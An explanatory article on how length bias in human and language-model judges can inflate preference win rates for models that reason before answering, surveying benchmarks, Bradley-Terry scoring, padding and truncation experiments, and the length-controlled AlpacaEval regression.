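# Length bias in preference win rates for models that reason before answering

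## How a preference win rate is computed and where reasoning enters

Developers often measure a language model's progress by its win rate. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and the win rate is the share of these comparisons that the model wins. Length bias is a judge's tendency to favor the longer answer more than its content justifies. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers have attributed higher win rates to those steps. If the steps also make the answers longer, part of the gain may come from length bias.

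Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a damp smell in a basement. One model immediately gives a forty-word reply that suggests running a dehumidifier, opening a window on dry days and looking for a leaking pipe. Another model first writes several hundred words of reasoning, in which it considers possible causes and drafts a reply, and then gives the user a 220-word answer with headings. This answer contains the same advice plus a useful test, which is to tape a square of foil to the wall for a day or two. Water on the room side suggests condensation, while water behind the foil suggests seepage through the wall. The answer also restates the question at the start and repeats the advice at the end. The judge picks the longer answer. The foil test, the headings or the amount of text may have decided it, and we can't tell which from the verdict alone.

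The working in this example is the reasoning text, and the 220 words meant for the user are the final answer.

### From single verdicts to a score

For a fixed set of prompts the arithmetic is simple. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the win rate of a model m against a reference model b as

win rate(m, b) = 100 × the average, over all prompts, of f(answer of m, answer of b, prompt)

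where f is the judge's verdict as a number from 0 to 1. A human vote for one side gives 0 or 1. A language model can instead give a probability, so verdicts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts make a win rate of 60%. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%.

The judge may be a person or a language model. Some language-model judges are chat models that receive both answers with instructions for comparing them. Others are reward models, which developers train on preference data to give one answer at a time a numerical score; the answer with the higher score wins. *Thinking LLMs* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, used one judge of each kind. The first writes an analysis and then names the winner of a pair, and the second, a smaller reward model, outputs only a number.

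AlpacaEval is the simplest of the common benchmarks. Its prompts represent what people typed into a public demo of an early chatbot. Its score is the average probability just described, with the order of the two answers randomised.

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe Arena-Hard, a benchmark they built to separate strong models better. They sorted 200,000 prompts from users of a public voting site into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and required domain knowledge. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The judge writes its own solution to each prompt, then states its preference between the tested model's answer and the reference model's on a five-point scale. It judges each prompt twice, swapping the answers' positions, because judges can favour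 an answer for its position. A statistical fit to the resulting 1,000 judgments per model gives its win rate against the reference model. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a later version has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as judge.

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) takes its tasks from a million logged conversations between users and chatbots, and guides the judge with a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. Its pairwise measure, WB-Reward, gives a model +1 for an answer that is much better than the reference answer, +0.5 for slightly better, 0 for a tie, and the matching negative values for losses. WB-Reward averages these scores over three reference models of different strength. An average of zero is the counterpart of a 50% win rate. For a second measure, WB-Score, the judge grades each answer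 on its own from 1 to 10.

Public voting sites work differently because they have no reference answer. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users write their own prompts and see answers from two anonymous models side by side. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues chose comparison over grading because a crowd of strangers will not share a grading scale (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Voters choose whether the left answer is better, the right is better, the two are tied or both are bad, and only then does the site reveal the models' names (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking (Arena, *FAQ*), and a model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the public list (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Scale AI runs a similar site, which it describes in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

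| | Prompts | Mean length of the user's query | Answers compared with those of | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 165 characters | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard (first version) | 500 | 406 characters | GPT-4 (0314 version) | GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| WildBench | 1,024 | 979 characters | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena | written by each user | varies | another anonymous model | the user |

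How much reasoning can help depends partly on the mix of prompts. Lin and colleagues count 6% coding and 3% mathematics tasks in AlpacaEval, compared with more than 57% coding and debugging tasks in Arena-Hard. Working through a problem in steps can help more with debugging than with "What is the capital of Australia?", an actual AlpacaEval prompt. A gain from reasoning on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that reasoning would help on another.

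### The logistic function and the Bradley-Terry model

Raw win rates from a voting site are hard to compare, because one model may have met weaker opponents than another. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every system a strength score and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two scores. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

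The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Reversing the sign gives the complement (a difference of −1 gives 27%), so the two probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose a plain model P wins 73 of 100 comparisons with an older model O, and a reasoning model R wins 82 of 100 against the same O. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set O's score to 0. P's score is then the logarithm of its odds of beating O, ln(73/27), or 0.99, and R's is ln(82/18), or 1.52. R leads P by about 0.52, which the logistic function converts to a 63% chance that R beats P, although nobody has compared the two directly.

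No set of model scores fits real votes exactly, so Chiang and colleagues look for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. They give less weight to votes on pairs that the site showed often, so that frequent match-ups do not dominate. Many leaderboards report the scores on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a lead of 50 points means an expected win rate of about 57%.

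A win rate depends on the opponent. R's win rate is 82% against O but only 63% against P. The same increase in score also changes the win rate by different amounts depending on where it starts. An extra half point of score raises a win rate from 50% to 62%, but from 90% only to 94%, so a reported gain of four percentage points reflects a larger increase in score at 90% than at 50%.

The basic model gives each system a single score and has no separate term for length, so if voters prefer long answers, a wordy system's score will include that preference. Length-controlled win rates, which Dubois and colleagues introduced for AlpacaEval, and style control, which Arena applies to votes, both add a length term to a logistic formula of this kind.

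### Asking for reasoning, training for it, switching it on

The easiest way to get reasoning text is chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs a model to write down its steps. These steps usually become part of the answer, but the prompts in *Thinking LLMs* keep the two separate. One instructs the model to put its thoughts after the phrase "Here is my thought process:" and its reply after "Here is my response:". The other calls for a draft and an evaluation of the draft before the final reply. A simple text search then separates the thoughts from the reply. Both prompts also call for a reply that is "comprehensive and detailed", which could lengthen the answer whether or not the model reasons. Small details of wording like this matter when the model is compared with one that received a different prompt.

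Unlike prompting, training changes the model itself. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) train models to write a reasoning trace z and then a response y to a prompt x. The training aims to raise the average of r(x, y), the score that a reward model gives the response. The trace is not scored, so it improves only insofar as better traces lead to higher-scoring responses. In mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a check that scores a correct answer 1 and any other answer 0, regardless of length. A reward model trained on human preferences may pick up their bias toward longer responses. With either kind of reward, training can change how a model writes its final answers as well as how it reasons, so a fair comparison needs a model trained the same way but without the reasoning.

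Some models can either reason before answering or answer directly. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang et al., 2025) describes a family of models with a thinking mode for multi-step problems and a non-thinking mode for quick replies. Commercial services now offer adjustable levels of reasoning more often than an on/off setting. OpenAI lets developers set reasoning effort at levels from "none" to "max", depending on the model. Most Anthropic models have thinking on by default or let developers enable it with one parameter.

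Thinking cannot be turned off on some recent models. According to documentation from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), its testing software can disable thinking on Claude Opus 5 but not on Claude Opus 5.5 or the Fable 5 models. In June 2026, the *Leaderboard Changelog* of the voting site Arena listed claude-opus-4-8 and claude-opus-4-8-thinking as separate entries, so the same model could be compared with and without thinking. By the autumn, many new entries had effort labels instead, such as gpt-6-astra-max or claude-opus-5.5-high. Comparing two effort levels measures the effect of more reasoning against less, not of reasoning against none.

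### What the judge gets to see

As Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning*, reasoning text is ordinary text that a model writes before its final answer. Software then routes it into a separate stream. Makers of closed models usually hide that stream from users, but users can see it in open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). Anthropic's interface returns either a summary of the reasoning or, by default on many of its models, an empty field.

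A win rate depends on the text the judge sees. Reasoning is hidden if the evaluator removes it before judging and visible if the judge sees it, so the same open-weight model can have visible reasoning in one experiment and hidden reasoning in another. When reasoning is visible, the judge reads it together with the final answer, and both count toward the response's length. Hidden reasoning adds nothing to that length, even if it runs to several thousand words.

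When the Arena-Hard judge writes its own solution before its verdict, that text is part of the measuring procedure, not part of either answer.

### Why a higher win rate has several possible causes

Reasoning can improve the content of the final answer. In the basement example, the model may have found the foil test by going through possible causes. Reasoning can also make the final answer longer without making it better. A model that has just listed six considerations may report all six, with headings and a summary, when two would have been enough. If the judge can see the reasoning, they may also take its apparent care as a sign that the conclusion is right. Hiding the reasoning text prevents this last effect, but not the effects on content and length.

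A vote or a judge's verdict records only the combined effect. Chen and colleagues describe the voter as choosing the answer with the higher perceived quality, which depends partly on how closely the voter reads. A voter who skims may well judge a longer answer to be better because of its length.

Suppose a model's win rate is 50% without reasoning and 60% with it, and the judge doesn't see the reasoning. On the logistic scale, the model's score rises by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. In the simplest account, this gain is the sum of a content effect and a length effect, but the win rate doesn't determine the size of each. The gain could be 0.41 from content and nothing from length, or 0.10 from content and 0.31 from length. It could also be −0.20 from content and 0.61 from length, in which case reasoning made the answers worse and the judge preferred them anyway. Testing on a hundred times as many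 prompts would measure the win rate more precisely but would not separate the two effects.

Counting words doesn't help either, because the count doesn't distinguish useful text from repetition. The foil test accounts for part of the longer answer's extra length, and a judge who prefers that answer because of the test shows no bias. Only a preference for the rest of the extra text, which restates the question and repeats advice, would count as length bias.

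## Experiments on whether judges and people reward length itself

To test whether judges reward length itself, experimenters have lengthened or shortened an answer, shown a judge both versions and recorded which one wins. They know what was added or removed, whereas a word count alone cannot separate useful text from repetition. It is hard to change only the length, because almost any added sentence has some content that a judge may have good reason to like.

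The designs in use differ in what they hold fixed, and therefore in what a preference for the longer answer can show.

| What the experimenter does | What stays the same | What a preference for the longer answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or pads an answer without adding facts | The facts | Length bias, provided the padding has no value for a reader |
| Cuts a complete answer short | The text that remains | Either a liking for length or attention to missing content |
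| Tells one model to write briefly or at length | The model and the question | That the win rate depends on the instruction, whether or not the added text deserved credit |
| Compares a judge's choices with people's on the same pairs | Both answers | That the judge leans toward length more than those people do |
| Relates length to scores across unaltered answers | Whatever the analysis adjusts for | That longer answers score higher, for any reason |

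Only repetition and padding come close to changing length alone. In a correlation across unaltered answers, the longer ones may simply be better.

### Asking one model for more or less detail

In the best-known test, Dubois and colleagues had six models answer the AlpacaEval prompts three times: once with no extra instruction, once with the instruction "Answer with as much detail as possible", and once with an instruction to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each set with the usual reference answers.

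| Model | Concise | No instruction | Detailed | Rise in log-odds, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 1.80 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 (0613 version) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% | 1.07 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 1.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% | 0.61 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 0.38 |

GPT-4 Turbo scores exactly 50% without an instruction because its ordinary answers are the reference answers. Adding a one-sentence instruction moved its score as low as 22.9% and as high as 64.3%. The last column gives the changes on the logistic scale, where a rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41. The difference between GPT-4 Turbo's lowest and highest scores is more than four times that.

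The instruction also changed the order of the models. Claude 2.1 trails Mixtral by 2.6 points when neither gets an instruction, but it would lead by about six points if Claude alone were asked for detail.

Because each row compares a model with itself, the result can't come from better models also being wordier. But the instruction changes what an answer contains as well as how long it is. A model told to be brief might leave the foil test out of its advice on a damp basement, and a judge that marks it down for that omission isn't biased. The small gain for Alpaca, the weakest model, fits this explanation, since a judge that rewarded only length should reward a weak model for writing more too. The gain could also be small because Alpaca's answers did not get much longer. After a statistical correction for length, GPT-4 Turbo's three figures lie between 41.9% and 51.6%. This shows how much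 of the variation a length term can account for, but it doesn't show how much was undeserved.

Prompts that tell a model to reason before answering, like those in *Thinking LLMs*, may also ask for detail. In the table, asking for detail raised the ordinary win rate by 0.3 to 14.3 points without requiring the model to reason, so when such prompts beat direct answers, some of the gain may come from the request for detail.

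### Splitting the win rate into desirability and information

Length may matter to a judge mostly because longer answers carry more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, built a test around this idea. They divide the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts. Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer, which depends on things like correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language, and by definition not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the question. They measure it as conditional entropy, a quantity that is low for predictable or repetitive text and higher for varied text. For an answer z to a prompt x, they assume

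Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

where Q is quality, D desirability and H information mass. The win rate is then the share of prompts on which the tested answer has a higher Q than the reference answer.

To test the first part, the researchers varied desirability while keeping information mass as constant as they could. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the answers, including the ordinary ones used as the reference, and also judged them. When it was instructed to write answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, offensive or full of broad and unrelated details, each type won well under half of its comparisons. An instruction to reason soundly raised the win rate above 50%.

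In one variation, Hu and colleagues pasted the ordinary answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. The tripled answers won fewer than half of their comparisons with the single copies, so the preference of the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, for long answers is not a preference for word count alone. But verbatim repetition is an obvious defect. Real answers repeat themselves in other words, under a new heading or in a closing summary, and a judge that rejects verbatim repetition may well accept paraphrase.

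The other half of the test varied information mass. Hu and colleagues asked for either brief answers that kept to the crucial points or thorough ones that covered every relevant aspect. The brief answers won 16.0% of comparisons and the thorough ones 65.8%. Dubois and colleagues got similar figures from the same model with different wording. Ten reward models all scored the thorough answers highest and the brief ones lowest, with averages of 4.09 for thorough, 3.23 for ordinary and 1.16 for brief.

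Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information. The experiments support the weaker claim that a judge responds to both parts of the formula, but they don't show that the parts add together as they do in the formula. Information mass also rose steadily with word count in GPT-4 Turbo's answers, so comparing brief and thorough answers cannot separate the effect of information from the effect of length. The pasted answers can separate them, but only for crude repetition.

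A judge that prefers a longer answer because it contains more information may be right, so the preference isn't necessarily a bias. Entropy does not measure whether the reader needed the information. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 Turbo preferred an answer of roughly 600 words to a reference answer of roughly 200, while people preferred the shorter one, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the question. Another 400 words might have been worth reading if the question had been harder.

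### Padding and truncation

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used a more natural kind of padding to test five language models as judges between April and June 2025. For each of 50 questions in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expanded version with more elaboration but no new facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter, so +1 means it always picks the longer answer and 0 means it has no preference on balance.

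Soumik added 25 pairs of the opposite kind, in which the longer answer is better because the shorter one is missing content. Each pair compares a full answer, averaging 485 words, with a version cut off at about 40% of its length.

| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, step-by-step prompt | Padding score, rubric and both orders | Picks the full answer over the cut one, plain prompt |
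|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favored the longer version, GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude slightly favored the shorter one.

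The paper reports the split between judges in its abstract, detailed results, discussion and appendix, but a list of main claims at the start of the results section has all five models disfavoring the padded answers. The list cannot be right, since three of the five scores are clearly positive, and it is probably left over from an earlier draft. Soumik explains that the first analysis mistakenly scored the position of the answers instead of their length, and that the longer answer came first in 34 pairs and second in 16. The table shows the corrected scores.

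Claude's corrected score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means that it chose the shorter answer just six more times than the longer one. With so few pairs, chance could shift a score by roughly 0.25 in either direction, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may not be real. The scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are too large for chance to explain.

Claude's score also depends on the judge's instructions. It turned positive when Soumik asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, and rose to +0.14 with a prompt that combined such an analysis with a scoring rubric and presented each pair in both orders. GPT-4o's score also rose, from −0.04 to +0.28. With either of the more elaborate prompts, all five judges favored the longer answer. The rubric may contribute to this, because two of its five criteria are completeness and depth of reasoning, and a judge can mistake padding for either.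 Benchmarks often use similarly elaborate prompts. The Arena-Hard judge writes its own solution first, and the WildBench judge works through a checklist, so testing the same model with a plain prompt may understate how much it favors length on these benchmarks.

The design requires the padding to be worthless, but it may not be. Gemini Flash was instructed to elaborate without adding facts, and elaboration can still help a reader, for instance by spelling out a step in a calculation that a 64-word answer skips. In addition, the expansion was shorter than the base answer in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in almost a third of the test the longer text was not the padded one. The positive scores show that three judges preferred longer answers with little or no extra factual content, but not that the extra text was useless.

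In the truncation pairs, the judges picked the full answer 88% to 100% of the time, so they were not always preferring brevity or ignoring both length and content. But a judge that only counted words would pick the full answer every time, so a high score on this test is not evidence against length bias. Across the two tests, GPT-4o and Claude with the plain prompt accepted extra length when it carried content and gave no clear credit for it otherwise, as an unbiased judge would.

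Soumik also tested formatting by giving each judge the same answer as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for the formatted version was +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Gemini Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. For every judge but Llama, formatting had a larger effect than padding. Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges other than GPT-4o. Longer answers often have more headings and lists, so part of the apparent preference for length in ordinary comparisons may be a preference for formatting.

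### Judges compared with people

Another way to control for content is to leave the answers unedited and have people choose between the same pairs as the judge. If the judge picks the longer answer more often than people do, answer quality alone can't explain the difference, because both saw the same text.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and twelve language-model judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professional annotators compared the answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, checking facts where necessary and writing a reason for each choice. They spent about 12 minutes on each pair. Each model judged every pair in both orders.

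On average, the judges favored the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did so in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favored it more often than people did. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often when the lengths were within 25% of each other (a difference of −0.2 percentage points). When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did. Among the questions put to the judges, the gap was largest for naturalness, at 6.5 points, and smallest for relevance, at 1.4.

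The pattern does not hold in every language. The judges' excess preference was between 7.5 and 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu. It was slightly negative in Yoruba (−0.7) and more so in Hindi (−2.8), because the Hindi annotators chose longer answers especially often. Excluding three small judge models that often failed to give a usable verdict brings both figures close to zero. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to language, since the seven sets differ in size, in the mix of tasks and in the models that wrote the answers. They also note that length and content vary together in their data, so the gap between judges and annotators does not isolate an effect of verbosity. For example, a judge might give more weight than an annotator to a point that only the longer answer makes.

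Hu and colleagues also had people judge the brief and thorough answers. People gave the brief answers a win rate of 10.8% and the thorough ones 61.6%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave them 16.0% and 65.8%. Thorough answers therefore scored 51 points higher than brief ones with people and 50 points higher with the model. In this experiment, the model was no more sensitive to the change than people were, and it gave the brief answers a slightly higher win rate.

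Neither comparison shows how large the judges' bias is, because people are not a neutral standard. If annotators also give length more credit than it deserves, the excess of 9.1 points understates the judges' bias, and a judge that matches people perfectly has the same bias they do. The excess overstates the judges' bias if annotators overlook good points deep in a long answer. Only one annotator labeled each pair in *PRIMEAPE*, with a second person reviewing the work, so the data cannot be used to measure how much people disagree.

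### Doubled length in medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) has the newest judges, but it did not alter the answers they judged. It used 620 questions that practicing US physicians had put to a medical search service. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered every question. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, shown in random order without model names. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

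Ansari and colleagues mainly studied whether judges favor their own answers, but they also measured how rank relates to length. They compared answers to the same question under the same judge, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and its position in the list. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.43) and a rubric score 0.59 points higher. In a list of eight, an answer can move at most seven places. The improvement in rank was larger for simulated consultations between a model doctor and a model patient, rising from 1.66 places after two turns to 3.00 after six.

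These associations are large, and they can't arise just because strong models write long answers, since the analysis accounts for which model wrote each answer. But a given model may write more when it has more to offer. It will write a longer answer when it knows four relevant drug interactions than when it knows one, and completeness is one of the five criteria. A doctor who asks a patient more questions also produces more text. The 1.31 places therefore combine deserved and undeserved credit in unknown proportions. The physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so there is no expert ranking to compare with the judges' ranking.

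Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) that separated length from content by pairing long medical responses with questions they did not answer. Some language-model judges still gave these responses high scores. Since a response to the wrong question is of little use however detailed it is, such scores are much stronger evidence of bias than any correlation between length and rank.

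### Longer explanations and people's confidence

People were the standard in several of these comparisons, but length affects their judgments too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how length affects people's confidence in an answer. Participants saw a question, a language model's answer and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The experiment ran three times, with 60, 60 and 59 people, using explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and each person judged 40 questions.

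The explanations came in three lengths and three degrees of expressed certainty. For the three models, the median length was 115, 64 and 95 words for long explanations and 34, 24 and 24 words for short ones. The shortest responses, about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was, with no reason. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often with each of the nine kinds of explanation. The model's answer to a given question was the same in every version, so its chance of being correct did not change with length.

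People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after none. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors of 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short against none. A Bayes factor is how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. Both values count as strong evidence that confidence differed, but they don't measure how large the difference was.

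Long explanations made people trust the answers more but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favors no difference.

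This experiment comes closer to demonstrating length bias than most tests on language models, because it compares people's confidence with a known standard of correctness. But the long explanations differed from the short ones in content as well as length, and some short ones had other faults. In one printed example, a short, tentative explanation for option A ends by giving D as the correct answer, which would lower anyone's confidence at any length. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right less often than the model was. Readers who know the subject might rely less on length, but people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

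In a preregistered experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta answered half the questions correctly. Each answer was either a single sentence or came with a paragraph of explanation, and it appeared with or without links to sources. Each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and sources once.

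| Responses without sources | Correct answer, bare | Correct answer, explained | Incorrect answer, bare | Incorrect answer, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who gave Theta's answer as their own | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence in their own answer (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |

Explanations raised agreement by 11.0 points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because those answers often matched what participants already believed. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

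The smaller increase, 4.6 points, is also less certain, since with 308 responses in each column it is roughly one and a half standard errors. Taken at face value, the two increases leave a small net benefit. Participants' accuracy rose from 67.2% to 78.2% on questions where Theta was right and fell from 21.8% to 17.2% where it was wrong, an average gain of about three points. But participants rated the explanation of a wrong answer about as good a justification as that of a right one, 5.51 against 5.52. A preference vote is something like this rating, since the voter usually has no answer key.

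Kim and colleagues varied whether an answer came with an explanation, not how long the explanation was, so their result can't be attributed to length alone. A paragraph gives reasons that a single sentence lacks, and it is sensible to want reasons. Soumik gave language models two versions of an answer with the same facts and different lengths, but neither experiment with people did this. Together, the two experiments with people show that additional explanatory text makes them more willing to believe an answer, even when it is wrong. Voters on public sites also see such text, as do judges who read a model's reasoning along with its answer.

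Participants did, however, respond to the content of the explanations. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants followed Theta's wrong answer less often after a contradictory explanation than after a consistent one or none at all. Links to sources also helped. When there was no explanation, links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%, even though participants clicked on a link in fewer than 30% of cases.

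## Ways of correcting a win rate for length

Models' answers differ in length and content together, so correcting a win rate for length means estimating what the judge would have chosen if the two answers had been equally long. The usual approach is to fit a formula that predicts the judge's verdicts from the difference in length and other variables, then set that difference to zero. Another is to compare each answer with a reference answer of about the same length.

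### The length-controlled AlpacaEval regression

Dubois and colleagues ask what a model's AlpacaEval win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference answers. They predict each verdict with a logistic formula that has three terms:

P(model m beats reference model b on prompt x) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

- model term = θ(m) − θ(b)
- length term = φ(m) × tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s)
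- instruction term = (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) × γ(x)

The model term is the difference between two strength scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The length term divides the difference in length between the two answers by s, the standard deviation of that difference, and applies the function tanh, which keeps the result between −1 and +1. Tanh is steep near zero and flatter further out, reaching 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three. Dubois and colleagues chose it because they expected each further increase in length to matter less. Each model m has its own coefficient, φ(m), which measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on that model's answers.

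The instruction term accounts for prompts on which the reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, is unusually strong or weak. If GPT-4 Turbo writes especially good code, other models will tend to lose on coding prompts. The number γ(x) represents this difficulty for prompt x, and ψ(m) − ψ(b) represents how much it affects model m. Including the term makes the other estimates more precise.

To get the corrected rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the length term and average what is left:

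length-controlled win rate(m, b) = 100 × the average, over all prompts, of logistic(θ(m) − θ(b) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) × γ(x))

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself because every term is then zero. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so their rates add up to 100%.

In an invented example that omits the instruction term, the model term is 0.2, the length coefficient is 0.6, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer. The length term is then 0.6 × tanh(1), or 0.46. Adding the model term gives 0.66, which the logistic function converts to a win rate of about 66%. With the model term alone, the win rate is 55%, so the correction removes 11 points.

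| Length difference, in standard deviations | Length term | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.46 | 44% | 55% |
| 0 | 0 | 55% | 55% |
| +1 | 0.46 | 66% | 55% |
| +2 | 0.58 | 69% | 55% |

If the same model's answers were one standard deviation shorter than the reference answers, it would lose most of its comparisons, and the correction would raise its score.

### Fitting the regression

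Dubois and colleagues first fit all the models on the leaderboard together to estimate the difficulty γ(x) of each prompt, with ψ(m) − ψ(b) fixed at 1 for every model. They then keep these difficulties and fit each model separately, which gives three numbers per model, for strength, sensitivity to length and sensitivity to difficulty. Because each model is fitted separately, adding a new one to the leaderboard does not change the scores of the others.

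Both stages choose the parameter values that bring the predicted probabilities closest to the judge's. With 128 models and 805 prompts, there are 1,189 parameters to estimate from 103,040 comparisons, but each model's own three parameters depend on only 805 comparisons. To avoid fitting noise, Dubois and colleagues add a penalty for large coefficients. They add a further weak penalty on φ, the length coefficient, to guard against a form of manipulation described below.

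### What the correction did to prompted answers

Dubois and colleagues first tested the correction on six models, each of which answered under three conditions: with no added instruction, when told to be concise, and when told to be detailed. The correction reduced the range of GPT-4 Turbo's three scores from 41 points to 10. Across the six models, it reduced the standard deviation of a model's three scores, relative to their size, from about 25% to 10%.

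| Model | Concise, corrected | No instruction, corrected | Detailed, corrected | Rise in log-odds from concise to detailed, raw | The same rise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% | 1.80 | 0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 (0613 version) | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% | 1.07 | 0.62 |
| Claude 2.1 | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% | 1.16 | 0.67 |
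| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Alpaca 7B | 4.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The two right-hand columns show the changes on the logistic scale, where the correction looks less uniform. It removed nearly all of the effect for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo. More than half remained for GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5, and the effect grew slightly for Alpaca.

The instruction changes what the answers contain as well as their length, so a remaining effect could reflect a real difference in quality. It could also mean that the fitted length coefficient is too small. The test can't distinguish these explanations because nobody measured how much better the detailed answers were.

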